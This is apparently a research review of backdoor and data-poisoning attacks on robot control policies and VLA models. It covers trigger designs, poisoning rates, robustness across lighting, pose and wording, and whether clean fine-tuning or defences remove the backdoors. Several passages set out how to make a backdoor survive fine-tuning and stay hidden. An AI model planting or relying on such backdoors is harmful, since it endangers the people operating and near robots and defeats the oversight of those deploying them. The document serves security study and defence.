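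In the main experiment, the trigger was a box with a toxic-substance label, and the arm had to pick it up and put it on the right side of the table. At a 10% poisoning rate, a π0 model did this in 97% of triggered episodes on average and OpenVLA in 58%. In the remaining episodes, the OpenVLA arm usually tried to grasp the box, so the completion rate understates how often the trigger worked.

The paper's summary says that trigger size has surprisingly little effect, which is true only if the attacker trains a new model for each size. The researchers trained a separate OpenVLA model with each of four cookie boxes, which were 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the original length. The success rates were all between 48% and 55%. But when they showed a model a box of a different size from the one in its training, the backdoor mostly failed. The only exception was the original box, which also activated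 the backdoor in the model trained on the largest box.

This matters on a real table because a box looks one and a half times as large from 40 cm as from 60 cm. The simulated test may be harsher than a change of distance, though, because everything except the box stayed the same size. A wrist camera would also show the policy the box at many apparent sizes during each demonstration. Another weakness of the experiment is that its target behaviour was for the arm to pick up its usual object and put it in a new place, and Zhou and colleagues describe that version of the attack as unsuccessful.

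The colour results have the same pattern. When the researchers trained a separate model for each kind of packaging, success ranged from 62% with the original design to 77% with plain white. A model trained on the original packaging also responded to a box covered in random coloured noise, with 57% success, and a model trained on the noise-covered box responded to the original packaging with 48% success. The plain black and white boxes did not carry over like this. A real trigger that looks darker or more tinted than in training could therefore fail, although lighting usually changes an object's colour much less than new packaging does.

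Zhou and colleagues added copies of the trigger, a cookie box, but did not report results for a single trigger in different positions. A second box far from the first lowered success from 62% to 55%, and a third one close to the first lowered it to 27%. In some of these runs, the arm swung back and forth between two boxes. In others, it picked up the right one and then stopped, perhaps because the policy misidentified a box still on the table as the one in the gripper.

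The physical properties of the trigger can also limit an attack that requires the arm to grasp it. With a knife as the trigger, the arm completed the goal in only 26% of episodes and tried but failed in another 59%. Real friction and contact could make this problem worse. In the closest hardware test of such a goal, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, a real arm put the trigger object on a plate in 57.5% of trials.

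Results on the trigger's position differ between attacks. DropVLA's circle almost never worked in the centre of the image, but Fu and colleagues found that BadVLA remained highly effective in simulation when they varied the trigger's appearance, size and location. BadVLA changes how the model processes images and counts any failed task as a successful attack, so an imperfect response to the trigger may be enough, whereas DropVLA needs a particular action at a particular moment. The BadVLA result would also be less informative if each trigger variant had its own training run, as in GoBA's first size test.

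### What stayed fixed between training and test

| Study | Robot | Policy | Trigger | Poisoned share | Attack result | Light, viewpoint or placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* | FANUC, xArm 6 | ACT | Workshop objects | 10% | 36 of 40 | No variation reported |
| *AttackVLA* | Franka | π0-fast | Blue cube and a word | 4% | 50%, 200 trials | No variation reported |
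| *DropVLA* | Franka | π0-fast | Blue cube | 4% | 20%, 200 trials | Viewpoint, as the arm moved |
| *TrustVLA* | Piper X | π0.5 | Purple block | A third to a half | 58 failures in 60 | Viewpoint, from the wrist camera only |
| *When Attention Betrays* | Two-armed desktop robot | OpenVLA, DexGraspVLA | Chessboard | About 30% | 224 of 240 | Placement |
| GoBA | Simulated arm | π0, OpenVLA | Labelled box | 10% | 97%, 58% | Size and colour of the object |
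| BadVLA | Simulated arm | Three VLA models | Red mug | Attacker controls training | About 98% failures | Placement, in a later simulation |

None of the hardware studies in the table reports changing the lighting. In *DropVLA* and *TrustVLA*, the viewpoint changed only because a camera moved with the arm, as it had during training. The surroundings hardly changed, so these experiments don't test the claim in *State Backdoor* that visible triggers are unreliable in varied settings.

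The arm studies described here also do not report recording poisoned demonstrations in one room and testing the policy in another. An attacker who contributes public demonstrations would face that situation, recording the trigger with one arm at one table while the customer trains and runs the policy somewhere else. A simpler experiment with an existing backdoored arm would partly show whether the attack survives such a move. Researchers could move the overhead camera by 10 cm, change the lamps, or put the trigger somewhere it never appeared in the demonstrations, making one change at a time. With 30 to 40 runs per condition, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 90% to 60%. They should also test an unpoisoned policy with the same objects and changes, since moving the camera could make any arm miss its target.

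## Triggers that are not images

Changes in light and viewpoint can weaken visual triggers on robot arms, but they should not affect triggers made of joint angles, typed words or the feel of the ground underfoot. A joint sensor, for example, gives the same reading in sunlight and in the dark. But an arm's pose may be off by a degree or two, and people phrase instructions differently, so these triggers may not be reproduced exactly. A trigger made of ordinary movements can also occur by accident.

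### An arm's starting pose

*State Backdoor* tested its attack on the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm with six joints. The attacker poisons 10% of the demonstrations so that the arm fails when it starts from a slightly altered pose,

$$s_{\text{trig}} = s_0 + t,$$

where $s_0$ is the normal set of joint angles and $t$ is the shift. The poisoned demonstrations pair this pose with the reverse of every normal movement. An automated search chooses the shift. It favours shifts that a stand-in model learns easily and penalises large ones, because a person might notice an arm in a strange position.

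The attack success rate on the real arm ranged from 89.5% to 98.3% across 25 combinations of model and task. The researchers also tried two attacks with visible triggers, BadVLA and TrojanRobot, and tested all three in the LIBERO simulator.

| Attack | Trigger | LIBERO simulator | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State Backdoor* | Starting pose | 82% | 94% |
| BadVLA | Visible object | 82% | 67% |
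| TrojanRobot | Visible object | 79% | 56% |

*Attack success rates, averaged over all models and tasks.*

We would expect this pattern if a pose trigger avoids the problems of a camera. But the real and simulated tasks were different, so this is not a paired measurement. The visual attacks may also have done badly for other reasons. When Fu and colleagues used BadVLA's method on another arm, the arm failed in 58 of 60 runs with the trigger present.

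The attack success rate counts any failed task, and the backdoored policies already failed 11% of their real-robot tasks from the normal pose. The researchers do not report how often an unpoisoned policy fails from the altered pose, so some of the 94% could come from the awkward starting pose rather than the backdoor. In simulation, on the longest LIBERO tasks, a backdoored ACT policy failed less often with the trigger (45.7%) than without it (51.7%), yet those 45.7% still count as successful attacks.

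The researchers argue that the backdoor does not depend on vision, because the attack still succeeded 86% of the time after they cut image quality to 50%. This is weak evidence because the poor images also made the arm fail much more often at its normal task, and every failure with the trigger present counts as a success for the attack. If the arm appears in the camera images, the policy may even detect the altered pose partly from them.

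### How exact the pose has to be

*State Backdoor* reports no test in which the starting pose is slightly wrong. The closest evidence comes from a proposal to use the same trigger as a watermark, so that a dataset's owner could check whether someone had trained a model on it. The researchers ranked several candidate poses by how strongly each model responded to them, and the true trigger ranked first 97.3% of the time. The models can evidently tell the trigger from other poses, but the paper does not state how far apart the poses were.

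A simple calculation shows why the distance matters. Suppose the trigger is $d$ degrees from the normal pose, the arm's actual starting pose varies around the intended one with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy puts its dividing line halfway between the two poses. The chance that the trigger fails is then

$$P(\text{miss}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that a normal start activates the backdoor is the same. With $\sigma = 2°$, a shift of 10° gives an error rate of 0.6%, but a shift of 4° gives 16%. The search's preference for small shifts, which makes the trigger harder to see, therefore also makes it less reliable.

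A constant error would be worse. If the customer's arm had a 3° calibration error toward the 4° trigger, 69% of normal starts would activate the backdoor. These numbers are invented, and a policy might separate normal from triggered starts at a different angle. Still, an attacker who contributes data recorded on one cheap arm cannot be sure that another arm of the same model will report the same angles for the same pose.

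It is also unclear how long the trigger lasts. One equation in the paper gives the policy the starting pose at every step, while another gives it the current pose. If the policy reads the current pose, the trigger disappears as soon as the arm moves away from the starting pose, so the backdoor has to make the task fail within the arm's first few movements.

In *BAFFLE*'s simulated robots, the trigger did much more damage when it lasted for many steps in a row. When it appeared at 20 separate steps out of 1,000, average performance fell by 13% to 28%, depending on the robot. When it appeared for 20 steps in a row, performance fell by 54% to 65%.

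### Readings that only software can produce

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) also uses an altered starting pose, but feeds it to the policy at every step, regardless of where the arm is. On a physical arm, the joint sensors would report the movement. To reproduce this trigger, an attacker would have to tamper with the software that passes the readings to the policy, so it is a digital trigger.

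Syeda and Elmahallawy repeated the *State Backdoor* attack in this form on SmolVLA, using recordings from SO-100 arms. It succeeded in 86% of 100 held-out frames from a sorting task and 74% from a pick-and-place task. These rates show that the model learned to respond to the altered numbers, but not that setting a real arm to that pose would work.

Their own attacks combine the pose with other signals. In one, the pose activates the backdoor only if the instruction ends with a particular code word, and another code word switches it off. This attack succeeded in 66% to 67% of frames. A version that required both the pose and a faint image pattern was less selective. On the pick-and-place recordings, it activated in 43% of frames with the full trigger and 46% of frames with only part of it.

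*BAFFLE* wrote its trigger into the data too. For three simulated walking or hopping robots, it set three velocity values in the observation to their medians in the training data. It then added small random noise to test whether the backdoor needed exact values. Averaged over all tasks, performance fell by 31.0% without the noise and 30.4% with it. That average includes a driving task in which the trigger was a white patch in an image. Excluding that task, the losses were 30.7% and 30.3%.

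Results varied widely around this average, depending on the training algorithm. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, noise cut the loss from 35% to 16% for one algorithm and raised it from 59% to 73% for another. The trigger itself did little harm to unpoisoned policies, which lost about 4% on the robot tasks.

Tolerance to noise helps an attacker, but the test started from velocities that software had already set correctly. A physical robot would have to reach all three target velocities at the same time. Because each target is a median, the robot might also come close to the trigger during normal walking.

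### Stones underfoot

*StepTrigger* uses a more physical trigger, a patch of small stones, and the robot produces the signal by walking over it. But Zhang and colleagues simulated both the patch and the robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, in Gazebo and left testing on a physical Go1 to future work.

Contact forces rise and fall with every step, so a high force alone cannot serve as the trigger. The robot's software compares recent forces with a baseline for flat ground and flags unusual patterns, but it also flags some sudden stops, scrapes against walls and collisions. To make the planner produce the harmful target only on the patch, the researchers paired 124 flagged events collected there with that target and 1,311 collected elsewhere with normal targets.

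The planner made harmful choices in 61 of 80 patch samples (76%), but the test included only crossings that the software had already flagged. The researchers also excluded cases in which the robot fell or became unstable. The 76% therefore measures the policy's response but not whether the sensors record the patch.

Even that figure calls for some caution, because the paper describes the 80 samples as held out but the training set included all 124 patch events in the reported data. The test samples either came from another collection or overlapped with the training data.

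The patch also has a narrow working range. Zhang and colleagues warn that a sparse patch may not produce a reliable signal, while a dense or tall one may make the robot fall. An attacker on a real floor would have to find a patch between these extremes, and the right one would probably differ for a robot with a different gait or a softer foot.

### Typed words

A typed trigger word has no reality gap, because the robot receives the same characters that were in the poisoned dataset. The two experiments below used text instructions on real robot arms. A spoken trigger would also have to pass through a microphone and speech-recognition software, which could transcribe it incorrectly.

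In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained an SO-101 arm to put a Lego brick on a black square. The training data contained 320 clean episodes and up to three poisoned ones. Each poisoned episode repeated a single camera frame, put the made-up command "!Imperio" before the instruction, and gave one fixed position as the arm's target.

| Poisoned episodes | Success without the word | Success with the word |
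|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 25 of 90 |
| 1 | About 50% | 6 of 90 |
| 3 | About 50% | 0 of 90 |

*Runs in which the arm placed the brick. The researchers gave the rates in the last column as percentages.*

With three poisoned episodes, the arm locked into the fixed position and never completed the task (the exact 95% interval for its success rate was 0% to 4%). The poisoned episodes reused existing frames, so they required no new recording.

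The top row is a control that many backdoor experiments lack. The strange word alone cut an unpoisoned model's success from about 50% to 28%, so about half of the apparent effect of a single poisoned episode came from the word itself rather than the poisoning. The single episode also did not teach the arm the fixed position. The arm's predicted movements stayed about as close to the normal ones as before, but it usually failed to place the brick.

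Bühler and Schutera trained the model with the trigger word only at the front of the sentence, but the word also stopped the arm completely when it appeared in the middle or at the end. The response did weaken somewhat, as the model's predicted movements differed most from the normal task when the word was at the front and least when it was at the end. They tested only one trigger word and no misspellings or variants of it.

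In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used natural phrases to cause more precise failures. They linked each of four opening phrases, such as "From the robot's perspective", to a different mistake by a π0.5 model. They counted the attack as successful only if the gripper first closed or opened within about 3 cm of the place the attacker had chosen. They tested it on a six-joint ROKAE arm that moved an eggplant or a cup.

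| Mistake | Eggplant | Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes too early | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Gripper closes beside the object | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Gripper opens too early | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Gripper opens beside the destination | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

*Counts calculated from the reported percentages.*

Without a trigger phrase, the same model completed 28 of 30 eggplant runs and all 30 cup runs. Different phrases led to different mistakes at chosen locations, which general confusion cannot easily explain. These results are some of the strongest hardware evidence for a backdoor in a robot policy. However, the attack changes the training objective, so the attacker needs a model supplier's access, while someone who only contributes data could carry out the "!Imperio" attack.

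In simulation, Liu and colleagues also replaced one word in each phrase with a synonym, such as "viewpoint" for "perspective". Attack success fell by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. That tolerance helps an attacker who cannot control the exact wording, but it also means more innocent instructions might activate the backdoor. A customer could check for this by rephrasing ordinary instructions many times and watching whether the arm starts to make one consistent mistake.

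### The movements of other cars

A driver could trigger a backdoor by driving in a particular way, without putting anything on the road. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* used patterns such as two cars passing the victim car at the same time, one on each side. Temporal logic is a formal language for conditions over time, such as "this car enters that area between the third and fifth second". The researchers used it to score simulated trajectories and kept those that matched the pattern.

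When the target action was a sudden left turn, the backdoored car failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of triggered runs, compared with 0% to 34% without the trigger. All of these tests were run in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that gave the policy the car's speed and heading and ready-made features of its surroundings, rather than raw sensor data. A real car would have to estimate other cars' positions from noisy measurements, and a lorry could hide one from its sensors.

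The main tolerance problem was false activation. When the researchers trained the policy only on the true trigger, similar movements, such as one car passing instead of two, made the policy fail in 78% to 100% of runs. They then added the similar movements to the training data with normal driving as the correct response, and the failure rate in these runs dropped to between 9% and 13% on the medium and hard maps. *StepTrigger* uses the same remedy for scrapes and sudden stops. The remedy works for similar events that the attacker anticipates, but others will occur on public roads.

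A trigger that depends on the victim's own speed raises a further difficulty, because the attacker cannot set that speed directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, studied a trigger made of the victim's speed $v$, the speed $v_{\text{lead}}$ of a malicious car in front, and the gap $g$ between them. They chose states in which sudden acceleration $a$ by the victim would close the gap within a short time $t$:

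$$v_{\text{lead}}\,t + g \le v\,t + a\,t^2.$$

The leading driver can only brake or accelerate and wait for the victim to react. Li and colleagues learned an approximate model of how the two cars move, then worked backwards from the trigger to find the starting states from which the leading driver could reach it. From those states, the leading driver produced the trigger nearly 100% of the time in a traffic simulator. This rate excludes starting states from which the leading driver can't reach the trigger, and it doesn't measure whether a backdoored car responds to the trigger.

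## Whether later training on real data removes the trigger

A robotics team that downloads a base model usually fine-tunes it before use on demonstrations recorded on the team's own robot. Someone who gets a policy from a simulator may likewise train it further on real sensor data to correct for the simulator's errors. A backdoor from a model or simulator supplier would therefore often have to survive training on the customer's data, which would normally contain no trigger. In most experiments so far, nobody trained the policy again after the attacker had finished with it.

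### How clean data can change a triggered response

If the trigger never appears in the data, fine-tuning can change the policy's response to it only as a side effect. For one small training step, a standard approximation gives the size of that side effect:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\delta(s)) - \pi_{\text{old}}(\delta(s)) \approx -\eta \sum_i K(\delta(s), s_i)\, e_i.$$

Here $s_i$ are the clean observations and $\eta$ is the step size. With a squared-error loss, $e_i$ is proportional to the policy's error at $s_i$. $K$ measures how much the policy relies on the same parameters for both inputs.

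Later training on clean data therefore changes the triggered response very little if the policy already does well on that data, because every $e_i$ is small. It also changes the response very little if the policy handles the trigger with features that clean observations hardly activate, because $K$ is small. A backdoor should fade fastest when the customer's task is new to the policy and needs the same features as the triggered response.

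In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning lowers the policy's normal commands by 0.5. If the triggered command falls only 10% as much, it drops from its target of 1 to 0.95, which still counts as a success under the Daze paper's tolerance of 0.2. If it falls 80% as much, it drops to 0.6 and the attack fails.

Clean data can also work against a backdoor directly. Huang, Chen and colleagues trained VLA models on a mix of clean and poisoned demonstrations and found that the two kinds of data could push the shared parameters in conflicting directions.

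### The parts of a model that barely move

*Inject Once Survive Later* measured which parts of a VLA model change when a customer fine-tunes it. It compared OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, before and after clean training on several sets of simulated tasks and on real recordings. The image-processing network, the language model and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint state and output its actions.

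Small changes to billions of parameters can add up, so a part may behave differently even if each of its parameters changed only slightly. The researchers also compared each part's internal responses to the same inputs, and used both kinds of measurement to identify the stable parts.

They then planted backdoors in different parts of OpenVLA and fine-tuned each model on clean data. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate in simulation was 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% for one spread across the whole model, and 10.8% for one in the parts that change most. The last figure is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of a backdoor's effect.

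These rates use a formula from the BadVLA paper:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{S^0_{\text{trig}}}\right) \cdot \frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{S^0_{\text{clean}}},$$

with a ceiling of 100%. $S$ is the backdoored model's success rate at its proper task, with and without the trigger, and $S^0$ is the same for an unpoisoned model. The formula corrects for failures that the trigger object would cause in any model, which many of the robot-arm studies do not. It still counts every other failure as a success for the attack, whatever the arm does instead.

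The researchers call their attack INFUSE and compared it with BadVLA on several models.

| Model | Test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO simulator | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO simulator | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA | SimplerEnv simulator | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Real Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

*Attack success rates after clean fine-tuning.*

Two older attacks on OpenVLA had success rates of 27.4% and 7.8% after fine-tuning. A chart in the paper shows that they had been much more successful before fine-tuning, while INFUSE's success rate stayed high. Fine-tuning still weakened INFUSE somewhat by partly correcting the path that the simulated arm took when the trigger was present.

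### The Franka tests

On the real arm, the model had to knock an object over, cover one with a towel, or put one in a box. The triggers were everyday objects such as a blue mug.

| | Knock over | Cover | Put in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned, no trigger | 46% | 24% | 18% |
| Unpoisoned, trigger present | 45% | 24% | 18% |
| INFUSE, no trigger | 44% | 23% | 18% |
| INFUSE, trigger present | 8% | 6% | 2% |
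| BadVLA, no trigger | 43% | 24% | 17% |
| BadVLA, trigger present | 32% | 18% | 7% |

*Share of runs in which the arm completed its proper task, after clean fine-tuning.*

The second row shows that the trigger objects barely affected an unpoisoned model. INFUSE's 79.8% corresponds to a drop in average success from 28% to 5%, so the arm would have failed most runs even without the trigger. If each cell represents 100 runs, which would fit the whole-number percentages, INFUSE's drops are too large to be chance on any task, but BadVLA's drops on the first two tasks could be chance.

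The paper calls this result successful sim-to-real transfer. It describes poisoned demonstrations from simulated scenes, so the model may have learned the trigger from simulated images and still responded to a real object after training on real recordings. Neither Daze nor DGBA had to survive both changes. But the paper also says the researchers recorded the demonstrations by "kinesthetic control", which normally means guiding a physical arm by hand, so some of the poisoned data for the Franka model may have been real. The simulated tests also used different tasks, so the drop from 95.3% to 79.8% is not a paired measurement.

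### Conflicting results for BadVLA

Zhou and colleagues, who designed the BadVLA backdoor, reported that it survives fine-tuning. They planted it in models trained on one of four LIBERO task suites, then fine-tuned the models on another suite. Across the 12 combinations, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 71% to 100% and averaged 93%.

The backdoor may have been even more durable than those figures suggest. All 12 rates match what the formula gives when a model fails every triggered task. The lowest, 71%, came from a model that completed only 70% of its new tasks without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for an unpoisoned model. That model had learned its new tasks less well, but there is no sign that fine-tuning had weakened its backdoor.

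This is hard to reconcile with the 31.7% in the later test. *Inject Once Survive Later* argues that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the customer's fine-tuning. That influence could matter because BadVLA plants its backdoor in the image-processing part of the model. BadVLA's own training procedure then freezes that part while the rest of the model learns from clean data. If the later fine-tuning also kept that part frozen, the backdoor could not have changed, whereas retraining the whole model could change it.

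BadVLA's design should give it some protection even then. Zhou and colleagues found that their training lowered the similarity between the model's internal representations of clean and triggered images from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This should make $K$ small in the later layers. But retraining the image-processing part of the model could make the two representations similar again. Fine-tuning copies of one poisoned model with that part frozen and unfrozen would show whether this explains the conflict.

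### A targeted attack and an industrial arm

The tests of both those attacks counted any task failure as a success for the attack. Huang, Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a simulated arm had to put the trigger object on a plate. The backdoored model did this in 86.4% of episodes before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 training steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Each rate comes from 500 triggered episodes. The drop over the first 1,000 steps is too large to be chance, but the later one could be. The researchers attribute part of the decline to worse manipulation in general, so the model may have recognised the trigger more often than these rates suggest.

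The approximation predicts this slowing decline if the model learned the clean data early on, because its errors would then be small and further training would change the model little. A customer who trained for longer might therefore gain much less protection than the number of extra steps suggests.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* tested fine-tuning on a physical arm, using the screw-sorting task in which the backdoor had made the arm drop parts. The researchers ran five trials with the trigger present at each of three levels of fine-tuning, labeled 2%, 4% and 8%. The paper does not define these percentages, but they are presumably amounts of clean data.

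| Fine-tuning | Attack succeeded | Proper task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 8% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The table cannot show whether more fine-tuning helped, because five trials are too few. The exact 95% interval is 28% to 99.5% for 4 successful attacks in 5 and 15% to 95% for 3 in 5. Chance could also explain the difference between the combined 11 of 15 and the 19 of 20 that the two arms produced on this task before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning did not completely remove the backdoor, since the attack still worked in most trials.

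The zeros in the last column need more explanation because in four of the 15 runs, the arm apparently performed neither the attack nor its proper task. The backdoor may have partly activated, or fine-tuning may have damaged the policy. Runs of the fine-tuned policy without the trigger would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such runs.

### When the new data contain the trigger

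Fine-tuning works much better if the data pair the trigger with correct actions. *TMT* (2026), a paper mainly about detecting active backdoors, tested this in the LIBERO simulator. The researchers recorded a backdoored model's actions in a clean scene and replayed them in two copies of the scene, one with the trigger and one without. They then trained a copy of the model to produce those actions from both sets of images.

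| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 0% | 95.5% |

*Success at the proper task with the trigger present.*

Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on the clean images alone, so the experiment does not measure how much the triggered images contributed. The method requires the defender to have the trigger already, and few customers would. Real scenes would also be harder to match, because a robot arm rarely repeats a movement under identical conditions.

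A defender can instead try to estimate the trigger from the model and then fine-tune the model. Li, Fu and colleagues tested one such defence, BTI-DBF(P), on their robot with the chessboard trigger. The attack succeeded in 138 of 240 trials (57.5%), down from 224. Even when the attack failed, the robot often did not behave normally. With one of the two models, it completed its proper task in only 22 of 120 triggered trials.

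Resetting or removing parts of the model has not worked well either. *Inject Once Survive Later* reset up to 20% of the model's modules, which lowered INFUSE's success rate only from 95.3% to 90.4%. *State Backdoor* removed up to 10% of a model's neurons, and its starting-pose attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. That result is less informative because removing neurons also made the arm worse at its normal tasks, and the attack's success rate counts every failure as a success.

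A customer might also include the trigger in its training data by accident. A blue mug could easily be on the table during ordinary demonstrations, and the recordings would then pair it with correct actions. An attacker who chooses a common object as the trigger therefore risks that the customer's data will weaken the backdoor. A rare object avoids this risk but is harder to place unnoticed.

### Policies from a simulator

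Neither the Daze study nor the DGBA study reports fine-tuning its policies on real data. Either group could easily test the effect by measuring attack success with the foam cross or the floor patch before and after fine-tuning the policy on real runs without the trigger.

The results for VLA models may not apply to a policy that takes 84×84-pixel images. VLA models contain large pretrained parts that fine-tuning hardly changes. The image policy is usually a much smaller network, and if it was trained only on simulated images, all of it may have to change to work with a real camera. The backdoor could therefore fade faster, unless the simulated images were so realistic that the policy needs little change.

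Reinforcement learning on the physical robot could also undo Daze in a way that imitation could not. Unlike in the tampered simulator, the target action would cause real crashes and lower the reward, so each encounter with the trigger would help train the policy to ignore it. An attacker could avoid this by keeping the trigger away from the robot until fine-tuning was over.
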